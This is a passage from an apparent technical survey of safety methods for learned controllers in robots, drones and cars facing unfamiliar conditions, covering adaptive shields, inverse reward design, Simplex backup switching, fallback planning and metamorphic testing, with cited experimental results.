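Another approach is to vary the conditions during training, for instance by changing friction and mass between simulated trips. The controller then learns what works over the whole range. But if it can't tell which condition it is in, it has to settle on one compromise, like the car in the first section that had to drive at its fog speed everywhere.

Telling a controller the physical conditions may not be enough to maintain its performance and safety when they vary. Kwon and colleagues trained six established methods with fixed conditions, and again with gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping changing from one trip to the next. Although the methods received the true values as input, for one type of simulated robot the combined return (total reward) fell from 25.87 to 16.49 and the safety cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41. More varied training can therefore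 make a controller slower to succeed and less safe, at least for a given amount of training.

Some controllers keep learning after training. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) considers a controller that must improve in a new environment, such as one with unknown friction, without breaking its safety limit. The paper assumes that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Under this assumption, a car trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8 could encounter 0.45 for the first time, but not ice at 0.1.

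### Adapting to hidden changes in grip and mass

Kwon and colleagues propose a controller that estimates the current physical conditions as it moves and checks its actions against them. It predicts the next state of the robot, such as its position and speed, as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

Here s_t is the current state, a_t is the action, and g_1 to g_k are the learned functions. The controller chooses the weights b_i that best fit the robot's recent movements. If the robot starts to slide further after each command, the weights change, and both the controller and its safety check receive the new values without retraining.

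The safety check, called a shield, activates when the robot is close to a hazard. The controller proposes several actions, and the shield predicts the distance to the hazard after each one. It subtracts a margin based on the size of recent prediction errors, using the adaptive conformal method described earlier. The shield then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that are still safe after the subtraction. If none is safe, it picks the highest-scoring one. Kwon and colleagues also add a term to the training objective that discourages actions with a high long-term safety cost.

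They tested the method on two simulated robots, Point and Car, with four tasks each. The table gives the return and the share of time steps that broke the safety rule, averaged over three training runs. In the columns marked "adaptive", the method includes both the shield, which chose from 10 proposed actions, and the extra training term:

| Robot and task | RCPO | RCPO, adaptive | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian, adaptive |
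|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 16.4; 2.5% | 16.4; 2.3% | 18.2; 3.4% | 18.4; 2.9% |
| Point, press a button | 9.0; 1.7% | 8.2; 2.0% | 10.8; 2.9% | 10.2; 2.9% |
| Point, push an object | 0.1; 0.6% | 0.4; 0.7% | 0.2; 1.2% | 0.2; 0.9% |
| Point, drive in a circle | 30.8; 2.5% | 30.0; 2.2% | 30.9; 13.4% | 27.3; 2.4% |
| Car, reach a goal | 15.6; 2.2% | 13.7; 1.8% | 15.9; 3.4% | 16.9; 3.8% |
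| Car, press a button | 5.7; 1.9% | 5.5; 1.9% | 8.6; 3.6% | 7.6; 3.4% |
| Car, push an object | −0.1; 0.6% | 0.2; 0.9% | 0.0; 1.1% | 0.1; 1.1% |
| Car, drive in a circle | 11.8; 1.6% | 11.6; 1.4% | 11.5; 2.6% | 10.2; 1.0% |

With PPO-Lagrangian, the violation rate fell in seven of the eight tasks, though sometimes only slightly. The largest fall, from 13.4% to 2.4%, came with a 12% lower return. With RCPO, the violation rate fell in four tasks and rose in the other four. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The comparison also favors the ordinary versions, because they received the true values of the hidden conditions while the adaptive versions had to estimate them.

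These figures come from the training range, in which each physical quantity was between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. Kwon and colleagues then tested the controllers at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and added obstacles in three of the four tasks. They report that the RCPO version with both the shield and the extra training term still balanced return and safety well, while most of the ordinary methods lost one or the other.

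They also prove a limit on the long-run violation rate:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

The error margin fails in a share δ of steps, and the shield finds no safe action in a share ε̄. If δ is 2% and a safe action always exists, the limit on the share of unsafe steps is 2%. If no safe action exists in 10% of steps, the limit rises to 11.8%. A robot that enters a slippery area too fast may have no safe action left, however well the shield works.

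The shield also needs the first 100 steps of each trip to collect prediction errors before it applies the margin. The physical conditions then stay the same until the trip ends, so the experiments don't test a car that drives from dry road onto ice. All the tests were simulations. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee outside its assumptions, or if the data used to learn the functions g_i cover extreme conditions poorly.

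### Terrain the reward never described

The cases so far involve a correct objective and uncertain predictions, but the objective can also be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but it leaves out lava because she never expected any. A robot that optimises this reward literally may drive through lava to save time.

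Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete definition of it. The robot considers many possible true reward functions. It asks how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would have scored under each of them in the environments the designer had in mind. Each reward function has a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The probability that w is the true list is

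$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

Here w̃ is the written reward and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ̃ records how much of each feature the robot encounters there when it follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) adjusts for the scores that other written rewards would have achieved, and P(w) is the robot's belief before it considers the written reward.

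The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and changing the weight on lava does not affect the score. The written reward therefore gives the robot evidence about grass and dirt but leaves it as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose each step on dirt is worth −1, and the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for a step on lava. A short route has four steps of dirt and two of lava, while a detour has ten steps of dirt. The short route is worth −4 on average and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises the average takes the short route. In the worst case, though, the short route is worth −24 and the detour is still worth −10, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

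How cautious a robot is depends partly on how it defines the "worst case." *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several definitions. A robot can take the worst reward for each state separately or for a whole route, or it can compare each state with a familiar reference. One reward function might be the worst for the first half of a route and another for the second half. Judging each state separately combines the two, which makes the robot more cautious.

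Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world, where it helped the robot avoid lava and worked substantially better than taking the written reward literally. In the harder versions, the designer had not given the robot a label for lava, so it had to recognise from raw sensor values that the terrain was different.

Floodwater is a closer example for a car. If the training roads were dry, a reward for keeping to the lane and arriving on time gives no information about whether the car should drive through half a metre of water. Inverse reward design would favour another route, which is better than entering the water slowly. In fog, the objective of not hitting people is still clear, but the car cannot detect them reliably. Inverse reward design also makes a robot avoid harmless new things, such as a freshly painted red cycle lane, unless it has other evidence that the surface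 is safe.

### When a limit met in training no longer holds

A limit on average cost applies to the mix of conditions in training. In the first section's example, the chance of harm was 5% in fog and 0.05% otherwise, and the average met the 0.1% limit because only 1% of trips were foggy. If the company moves the same cars to a coast where 20% of trips are foggy, the average rises to 1.04%, about ten times the limit, even though the controller and its risk in each condition are unchanged.

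Mathematics provides a general limit on such an increase. If the cost of a trip is always between 0 and 1, then

$$J_C^{\text{new}} \le J_C^{\text{old}} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of trips. In the fog example it is 0.19, so the formula guarantees only that the chance of harm stays below about 19.1%. If every new trip is of a kind that never occurred in training, the distance is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

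The Lagrange multiplier doesn't correct this, because λ normally stops changing when training ends. If ice makes violations four times as frequent at any given speed, the car that learned to drive at 10 m/s with one violation per 100 km will now have four. It would have to slow to 5 m/s to meet the limit again, but it won't if it has learned only a fixed speed. A controller that also receives a measurement of grip can learn to slow on ice, provided that the training included ice and the measurement is accurate.

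Checking a controller's actions during use avoids relying on an average from training. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that a trained controller may break safety rules in use because reality differs from the simulator. Their shield checks whether the controller's planned actions stay safe for the next several steps. If they don't, it simulates other sequences, replaces the unsafe actions in them, and looks for the best resulting route. This can keep a robot from moving back and forth in front of an obstacle, which may happen with simpler shields that step in only at the last moment. In grid worlds with changed obstacles, the robot could find a good new route without more training.

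Jin and colleagues prove that their robot never breaks a safety rule if it starts in a safe state and its safety model includes everything the real environment might do. A shield for a car would need an equally complete model. If the model assumed the braking distances of a dry road, the shield would approve speeds too high for the car to stop in time on ice.

A controller could instead try to stay within conditions that resemble its training data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, show that it isn't enough to choose a familiar action at each step, because a familiar action can lead to a place from which every continuation is unfamiliar. They therefore rate an action by the least familiar moment on the best path that follows it:

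$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\; \max_{t\ge 0}\; \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

P(s_t, a_t) measures how common a state and action were in the training data, so a high G means the robot will at some point have to do something unusual. Suppose one turning has a density of 0.5 now but leads to a stretch with a density of 0.01, while another has a density of 0.3 throughout. A controller that looks only at the next step takes the first turning. G is 4.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so a controller that minimises G takes the second.

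Restricting a controller to familiar actions can keep a car out of an unfamiliar tunnel, but it can't keep fog from forming around the car. It can also discourage slowing down. If the training data contain only normal motorway driving, travelling at 30 km/h is unusual, and the controller may reject it. The developer would have to include slow motorway driving in the training data before the controller could use it as a safe response.

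## Handing control to a slower backup

A separate controller built to drive slowly avoids this problem. In a Simplex architecture, the learned controller drives until a runtime monitor raises an alarm, when a backup controller takes over. The backup is usually slower, and simple enough for engineers to analyse. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain that engineers can design the learned controller for performance without guaranteeing its safety, because the backup and the switching logic provide safety.

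The backup can be a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by making them roll and pull up. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the system stays safe only if the backup and the switching logic work correctly.

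### The deadline for switching

The backup must take over while it can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can take over there and stay within the safety limits from then on. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle, the stopping-distance rule gives the deadline, counting the delay between the alarm and the start of braking as reaction time.

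At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 m to stop, and a 0.8-second delay before braking adds 12 m. An alarm less than 40 m from the obstacle is too late to prevent a collision. The car hits the obstacle at 32 km/h if the alarm comes at 30 m, and at 46 km/h if it comes at 20 m. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as in the earlier example with its 3.4-second wait, would add another 51 m.

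The deadline also depends on grip. On ice with μ = 0.1, the alarm for the same car must come 127 m before the obstacle. If the switching logic is still set for braking at 4 m/s² and waits until the car is 40 m away, the car hits the obstacle at 47 km/h, even though the backup works as designed.

A monitor that measures how unfamiliar a scene looks does not account for this deadline, so it might raise an alarm 200 m before the hazard or 5 m before it. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) bases the switch on the deadline instead. The method treats all space that the robot's sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle, then calculates the states from which the robot could enter that space despite the best possible control. The learned planner keeps control until the robot reaches the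 edge of this set of states, and then a safe controller steers it away. Bajcsy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot whose learned planner used only a colour camera.

In fog, this method would make a car brake earlier, because less of the road ahead would count as clear. However, the method assumes that the surroundings are stationary and that the sensors work perfectly within their range. Fog makes the second assumption false unless the software uses the correct reduced range.

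Engineers still have to work out which states are recoverable. Jäger and colleagues did this for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. They simulated the backup from different starting positions and recorded how far the robot strayed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching logic depends on how engineers characterise the set of recoverable states. The backup takes over too late if the set is too large, and takes over when the learned controller could safely have continued if the set is too small.

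*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checking for an escape route during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. The vehicle keeps a sequence of backup commands that has already passed the check, and follows it if a new command fails. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally producing unsafe commands. Like the shields in the previous section, the check needs a correct model of how the vehicle moves.

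### What switching achieved for robots and drones

In an early experiment with learned navigation, Richter and Roy (2017, *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*) gave a robot a neural network for fast navigation and an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar images. In familiar kinds of places, the robot travelled 50% faster than with a safe baseline policy. When the images were unfamiliar, it went back to the safe policy, which also let it collect training data in new places without undue risk.

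Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, measured how much a backup helps a simulated quadrotor in four enclosed spaces, two simple and two reconstructed from scans of a real underground robotics course. The learned controller repeatedly evaluates 1,024 possible control sequences for the next 1.25 seconds, using a neural network to suggest promising ones. The backup finds a complete route to the goal on a map, surrounds it with a chain of obstacle-free spheres, and calculates a flight path inside them. The monitor estimates how common the shape of the space within a 6 m cube was in training. If the shape is rare enough, the backup takes over.

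Ward and colleagues trained the system in one small and one large space, then tested it on 100 pairs of start and goal positions in each of the four spaces. The table gives the share of flights that reached the goal and the average time the successful flights took. The "unlearned" controller samples control sequences the same way but without the neural network.

| Environment | Learned | Backup | Combined | Unlearned |
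|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, familiar | 100%; 36 s | 100%; 40 s | 99%; 39 s | 98%; 35 s |
| Small, unfamiliar | 71%; 28 s | 94%; 60 s | 92%; 51 s | 93%; 37 s |
| Large, familiar | 88%; 43 s | 93%; 145 s | 92%; 46 s | 90%; 46 s |
| Large, unfamiliar | 76%; 38 s | 86%; 133 s | 84%; 51 s | 78%; 41 s |

(The paper's text says that the learned controller fell from 93% to 76% in the large spaces, but its table of results gives 88% as the starting figure. The text appears to have swapped the learned controller's figure with the backup's.)

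In the small unfamiliar space, switching raised the success rate from 71% to 92%, too large a difference to be explained by chance. The improvement in the large unfamiliar space, from 76% to 84%, is less certain because it is based on only 100 flights. The combined system averaged 5.1 m/s there, compared with 6.0 m/s for the learned controller alone and 2.1 m/s for the backup alone, so it probably used the learned controller for most of the flight. This may be because the large space includes tunnels similar to those in training.

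In the small unfamiliar space, the unlearned controller succeeded about as often as the combined system and finished 14 seconds sooner, which weakens the case for switching. A developer should therefore check whether a simpler controller would be enough on its own before adding a monitor and a backup to a learned one.

The combined system succeeded slightly less often than the backup alone in all four spaces. Ward and colleagues suggest that the monitor's familiarity estimates were sometimes wrong, or that the backup failed more often when it took over mid-flight. The system often switched to the backup close to obstacles or during difficult movements, when recovery may no longer have been possible.

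### Switching on a prediction that the car can check

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, switch between a fast policy and a safe one according to a prediction about nearby traffic. In their highway simulation, a network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later. It expresses this as a score from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The car uses the safe policy whenever

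$$\hat\ell + q \ge q_{\text{safe}},$$

where ℓ̂ is the predicted score, q is an error margin and q_safe is a threshold that the developer chooses. The margin comes from an adaptive conformal method like the one described earlier, so recent errors widen it. For example, a predicted distance of 20 m gives a score of about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the car stays with the fast policy if the margin is 0.1 but switches if recent errors have raised the margin to 0.4.

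Huang and colleagues trained all the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and then allowed higher speeds, which took them outside their training data. A drive ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The table gives the average duration and speed over 500 drives:

| Speeds allowed | Fast policy | Switching | One policy trained with the margin as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s | 33.6 s; 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s; 24.2 m/s | 32.2 s; 29.4 m/s |
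| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s; 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s; 23.9 m/s | 25.0 s; 32.1 m/s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s; 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s; 25.3 m/s | 20.1 s; 34.0 m/s |

Switching let the car go much longer without a collision, but made it about 5 m/s slower in the conditions used for training. At the same level of safety, it also allowed higher speeds than versions that used an ensemble, dropout sampling or other measures of uncertainty.

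The single policy received the same error margin but used it poorly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the margin was nearly always small during training, so the policy never learned how to respond when it was large. Penalising large margins during training did not help. A hand-written switch doesn't have to learn this response, which is a good reason to keep the reaction to unfamiliar conditions outside the learned controller.

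The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often the predictions fall outside their margin, not how often the car crashes. The guarantee also requires the safe policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that the predictions become accurate again after the car has used the policy for long enough. Slowing down often makes prediction easier, though not necessarily in dense fog.

Another test used a four-legged robot whose camera-based position tracking could fail at high speed. Ten times a second, the controller multiplied a speed setting by 0.8 if it predicted tracking trouble and by 1.1 if it didn't. The setting could therefore halve in about 0.3 seconds but took more than twice as long to double. The robot followed a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon three times each. With the error margin, it ended closer to its starting point overall than without it, but usually took longer. Three runs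 per shape are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

### Preparing a fallback plan before the alarm

A fixed backup such as "stop" or "land" can be wrong where the alarm occurs. For example, a drone that lands on the nearest flat roof may land on a burning building. Large AI models can recognise such dangers, but they often respond too slowly for an emergency.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) therefore run the slow models during normal flight. One model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes 5.8 seconds. Another lists the kinds of danger to expect, such as high temperature or people nearby, which takes 4 to 16 seconds depending on the model. The drone stores the results. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone only has to compare its surroundings with the stored dangers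 (0.01 seconds) and plan a path to a stored landing place (1.3 seconds on average).

A drone can hover for 1.3 seconds while it waits for a plan. A car at 15 m/s travels 19 m in that time, so it would have to start braking before the plan was ready. If it waited for the landing-place model, it would travel 87 m.

The comparison with stored dangers uses a text model that turns descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A place counts as dangerous if its description is closer to a stored danger than nearly all descriptions of safe places are. This can distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder, even if the robot has never recorded an accident. On data from a real walking robot in a room under construction, the best text model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on dangerous and safe descriptions) of 90%. Asking a slow reasoning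 model directly gave at most 87%. But the text model that did best on invented boat scenes, with 97%, reached only 73% on the real robot's data, so a developer relying on synthetic tests could easily choose the wrong model.

In simulation, Ganai and colleagues' system produced safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods. However, the landing places are static, and the planner keeps a fixed distance from each danger. A roof that was empty when the drone stored it as a landing place may have people on it later. The method also doesn't yet cover fallbacks that a car might need, such as merging into a lane of moving traffic.

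### Recovering instead of only stopping

A robot that has stopped safely may still be stuck. In *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025), the monitor identifies which part of the image caused the alarm. If the cause is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot backs up by retracing its recent movements. After several failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

A four-legged robot was tested with this method in 20 trials for each kind of trouble. It recovered in 85% of trials when a moving obstacle suddenly appeared nearby, and in 75% when clutter blocked the way but a short detour existed. When it chose its recovery movements at random, it recovered in 55% of trials in both cases. The robot also completed a 300 m route through a plaza and a park without human help, despite getting into difficulty three times.

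A car's recovery movement can cause a new collision. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks each path before a simulated car follows it. If none of the driving model's paths passes, a vision-language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle in the next lane. The software then generates and checks several versions of that manoeuvre. If they all fail, it sends the reasons to the vision-language model, which chooses again. If nothing passes within the permitted number of attempts, the car brakes.

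The benchmark consists of ordinary routes and matching routes with unusual hazards. Adding the parts one at a time to the driving model SparseDriveV2 gave these results:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63% | 0.445 |
| With path checks and braking | 60% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of obstacles as well | 74% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83% | 0.145 |

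Path checks and braking prevented most collisions but left many cars stuck. Adding recovery manoeuvres produced about nine more successful routes per hundred, but also nine or ten more collisions. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how severe the collisions are, and a designer who prioritises safety might prefer the version that only brakes.

*AutoAgent0* also tests a monitor that slows the car when the driving model is uncertain which path is best. On a subset of the routes, the monitor reduced the success rate from 64% to 46%. In one case, the car hit a pedestrian because the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger a response.

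The path check has a gap. It rejects any path with a predicted collision in the next few seconds and scores the rest by adding up points for time to collision, progress and lane keeping. The threshold is 0.43, so a path that scores zero for time to collision with another vehicle can still pass with 0.58 points. The final braking response doesn't have to pass the check.

These safety gains also depended on pausing the simulator while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took 4 to 9 seconds, depending on the model. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers at least 60 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results don't show that the system would protect a car during the same delay on the road, and that a real car would need separate low-level safety control. This kind of recovery may therefore be most useful after a backup has stopped the car.

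### Protecting the trip as well as the vehicle

A backup can avoid every collision and still leave a drone without enough battery to return. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that rejects a command if it predicts that, within the next few steps, the vehicle would become unsafe, enter a forbidden area, or become unable to reach its checkpoints and goal with the remaining fuel.

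The tests used 108 simulated drives with faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Mission success was 44% both without a monitor and with a Simplex system that considered only driving safety. The new monitor raised it to 73%. When the monitor looked only one step ahead, success was 52% and the backup intervened about 17 times per drive. When it looked four steps ahead, success was 72% with about five interventions. On drives without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

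In all 30 drives that still failed, the backup had taken over, but it could only slow down and keep to its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Better detection alone would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. The experiment used faulty commands instead of fog or ice, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would predict a mission's outcome when the weather changes.

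### When to hand control back

According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup in a traditional Simplex system stays in control for ever once it has taken over. That would be a poor choice for a car that meets one patch of fog at the start of a long journey. Jäger and colleagues return control only when two conditions hold:

$$x' \in S \quad\text{and}\quad t \ge t_{\text{switch}} + T_d.$$

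Here x′ is the state the learned controller's next action would lead to, and S is the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. t_switch is the time of the switch, and T_d is the "dwell time", the minimum time the backup must stay in control. Without a dwell time, the vehicle could alternate rapidly between the two controllers and become unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. The 30-second wait in the fog requirement serves a similar purpose.

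Even with a dwell time, a car can keep switching between the learned controller and the backup. Suppose camera images blur at 25 m/s but not at 15 m/s. The backup slows the car, the images become clear and the alarm stops. The learned controller then returns to 25 m/s and the alarm starts again. With a 30-second dwell time, this cycle would repeat about every 30 seconds. A developer could instead return control with a speed limit of 15 m/s and raise the limit in steps as long as the alarm stays off.

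*AutoAgent0* returns control when a recovery manoeuvre has finished and one of the driving model's new paths passes the check. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller after it produces an unsafe command, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake. They applied their approach to a ground rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining could help with recurring errors, but a car that has just entered fog has little time to retrain its controller.

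### When one fault disables both controllers

A backup adds little protection if it relies on the sensor that has failed. Suppose the learned controller fails on 1% of trips, and the backup fails 1% of the times it takes over. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail on one trip in 10,000. But if half of the learned controller's failures come from a dirty camera that also blinds the backup, both fail on about one trip in 200, or 50 times as often.

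Some faults that trigger a monitor are of this kind, such as the blurred cameras that Hodge and colleagues list. In Ward and colleagues' drone, the learned controller, the monitor and the backup all use information about the shape of the surrounding space, so an error in that information could affect all three. The simulation had no such errors, so its results may overstate how much the backup would help in a real cave.

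When Wang and colleagues blacked out their robot's camera images, the robot detected the failure in all 20 trials. It could not recover, so after 5 seconds it stopped trying and asked for help. That is reasonable for a slow walking robot, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 75 m in that time.

A designer can give the backup a different kind of sensor, such as radar if the learned controller uses cameras, or choose a backup that needs no new view of the road. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes designs that can return at any time to the last safe path they calculated. A car that loses its cameras at 15 m/s can brake along such a path using only its wheel and steering sensors, as long as the last clear images showed at least 40 m of empty road. Someone could still step into that stretch after the cameras fail, and a car that was already going too fast to stop within the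 road it could see would have no safe path to return to.

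## Testing whether the system slows when it should

A tester can check a recorded drive against the fog requirement because the requirement names a speed, but for most scenes nobody can say exactly what the right speed is. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues give an example in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), in which a traffic light turns yellow as a car approaches at high speed. Whether the car should brake hard, continue or adjust its speed depends on the weather, nearby vehicles and other details. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, because the tester has no "oracle" that gives the correct output for every input.

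### Comparing two outputs instead of checking one

Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by comparing two outputs. Suppose a program should calculate sin(x), but the tester doesn't know the value of sin(1.3). The tester can still check whether the program gives the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π, which have the same sine. If the answers differ, the program is wrong, but matching answers could both be wrong.

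A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write it as

$$ir(x_1, x_2) \;\rightarrow\; or\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

Here f is the system, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the changed input. The input relation (ir) describes the change, and the output relation (or) describes how the outputs should compare. For a car, the relation might be that the chosen speed should be lower for x₂ than for x₁ when x₂ is the same scene with fog added.

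*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs such tests automatically. It starts with a one-second, ten-frame clip from a real drive. An AI model describes the weather, road type and nearby objects, and the system looks for a relation that suits them, such as "on any road, if snow replaces the current weather, the car should slow down". An image editor adds the snow, and a video generator turns the edited picture into a new clip. Automatic checks discard the clip if the road type has changed or the snow isn't visible.

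The driving model then predicts a speed for each frame, and AutoMT takes the median. The model passes if its median for the snowy clip falls below a band that reflects how much the predictions of several driving models vary. If the band runs from 11 to 13 m/s, a median of 10.5 m/s passes and one of 11.5 m/s fails.

### From steady steering to lower speed

Early tests of this kind checked steering rather than speed. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticised an earlier tool, DeepTest, for imitating rain by drawing lines over a picture. A failure on such a picture may be due to the picture rather than the driving model. They instead trained a generative network on 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos, and used it to convert sunny driving scenes to those conditions. Testing three driving models, they found thousands of cases in which the predicted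 steering angle changed by more than the allowed margin after the conversion.

The relation is reasonable because snow doesn't change where the road bends. But it doesn't check speed, so a car that steered correctly through a snowstorm at 122 km/h would pass.

Liang and colleagues took their relations from traffic law, which also covers speed. They chose 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three language models each rewrote every rule as a "Given, When, Then" sentence, using a fixed vocabulary for the road type, the change and the expected behaviour. The options for behaviour were to slow down, turn left, turn right or carry on as before. AutoMT then used a language model to answer three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the traffic rule supports it, and kept the version with the best answers. Three testing experts rated the results, and 93% of their ratings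 for Germany and 94% for California were "agree" or "strongly agree".

The source clips came from two public collections, with 217 from Germany and 167 from California. Only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic checks, mainly because the image editor often failed to make the requested change. The researchers trained six fairly simple driving models on the same two collections, and these had violation rates between 9% and 28%.

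Liang and colleagues say that AutoMT detects "up to 20.55% more" violations than other methods. That figure is the percentage-point gap for one model in Germany, whose violation rate was 25.71% with AutoMT and 5.16% with the method that found the fewest. AutoMT's lead over a stronger comparison, a set of nine relations written by experts, ranged from 1 to 14 points and averaged about 5. Some of that lead may come from harsher tests, since AutoMT made 46 kinds of change, including dust storms and crashes on the road ahead.

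To check whether the violations were unsafe, the researchers showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable. The drivers' judgements matched AutoMT's in 66.2% of cases. Random verdicts with the same violation rates would have matched in about 50%. The drivers disagreed with about a third of AutoMT's failures and about a third of its passes. They also agreed only weakly with one another. AutoMT can therefore help a developer find clips to review, but its verdicts are too unreliable to decide whether a system passes.

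### Why a lower speed doesn't prove safety

The disagreements show that the relation checks only whether speed falls, not whether it falls far enough or needs to fall at all. In one clip with an added red light, the model slowed down and passed the test, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, the model kept its speed after AutoMT added snow. It failed the test, but the drivers thought the speed was safe.

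A car that is already slow enough doesn't need to slow further. One expert strongly disagreed with a relation that required a car to slow after a 50 km/h sign, because the car might already be below 50. AutoMT tries to avoid this problem by choosing source clips in which the car exceeds the limit. For fog, no sign gives the limit. A weaker relation could require only that the speed not rise, but a car that kept to 122 km/h in fog would then pass.

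The edited clips can also give misleading test results. The drivers rated 64.5% of them as more realistic than not, but complained that trees had disappeared or that the picture was blurred. A driving model may pass or fail because it responds to such a flaw instead of to the snow.

Guo and Song (2026) designed a more controlled comparison in *Hidden Hazards*. They added a dark patch, like dirt on the lens, to 688 recorded scenes with a road user in the car's path. In one version the patch hid the road user, and in the other it covered the far side of the picture. The picture quality was equally poor in both, so any difference in the planned path should come from hiding the hazard.

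The planner AutoVLA had a collision rate of 20.9% when the patch hid the hazard, compared with 16.1% in the clear picture and 16.9% when the patch was elsewhere. In 92% of the scenes where AutoVLA collided only when the hazard was hidden, its plan covered more distance than it did with a clear view. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when the hazard was hidden, and its collision rate hardly changed.

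Qwen-Drive's results were different on night recordings. It still slowed slightly more when the patch hid the hazard than when the patch was elsewhere, covering about half a metre less over five seconds. It would therefore have passed a test that checked only for lower speed, even though its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher.

Artificial fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 percentage points, from 2.4%, and the planner didn't slow down. But in a second set of 599 scenes, fog made no significant difference to either of the two planners tested, so the first result may depend on the scenes chosen. In many of the first scenes, the car also had little speed to lose. Its median speed in the original collection was 1.9 m/s, and it was standing still in more than a third of the scenes.

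### Searching for scenes that cause trouble

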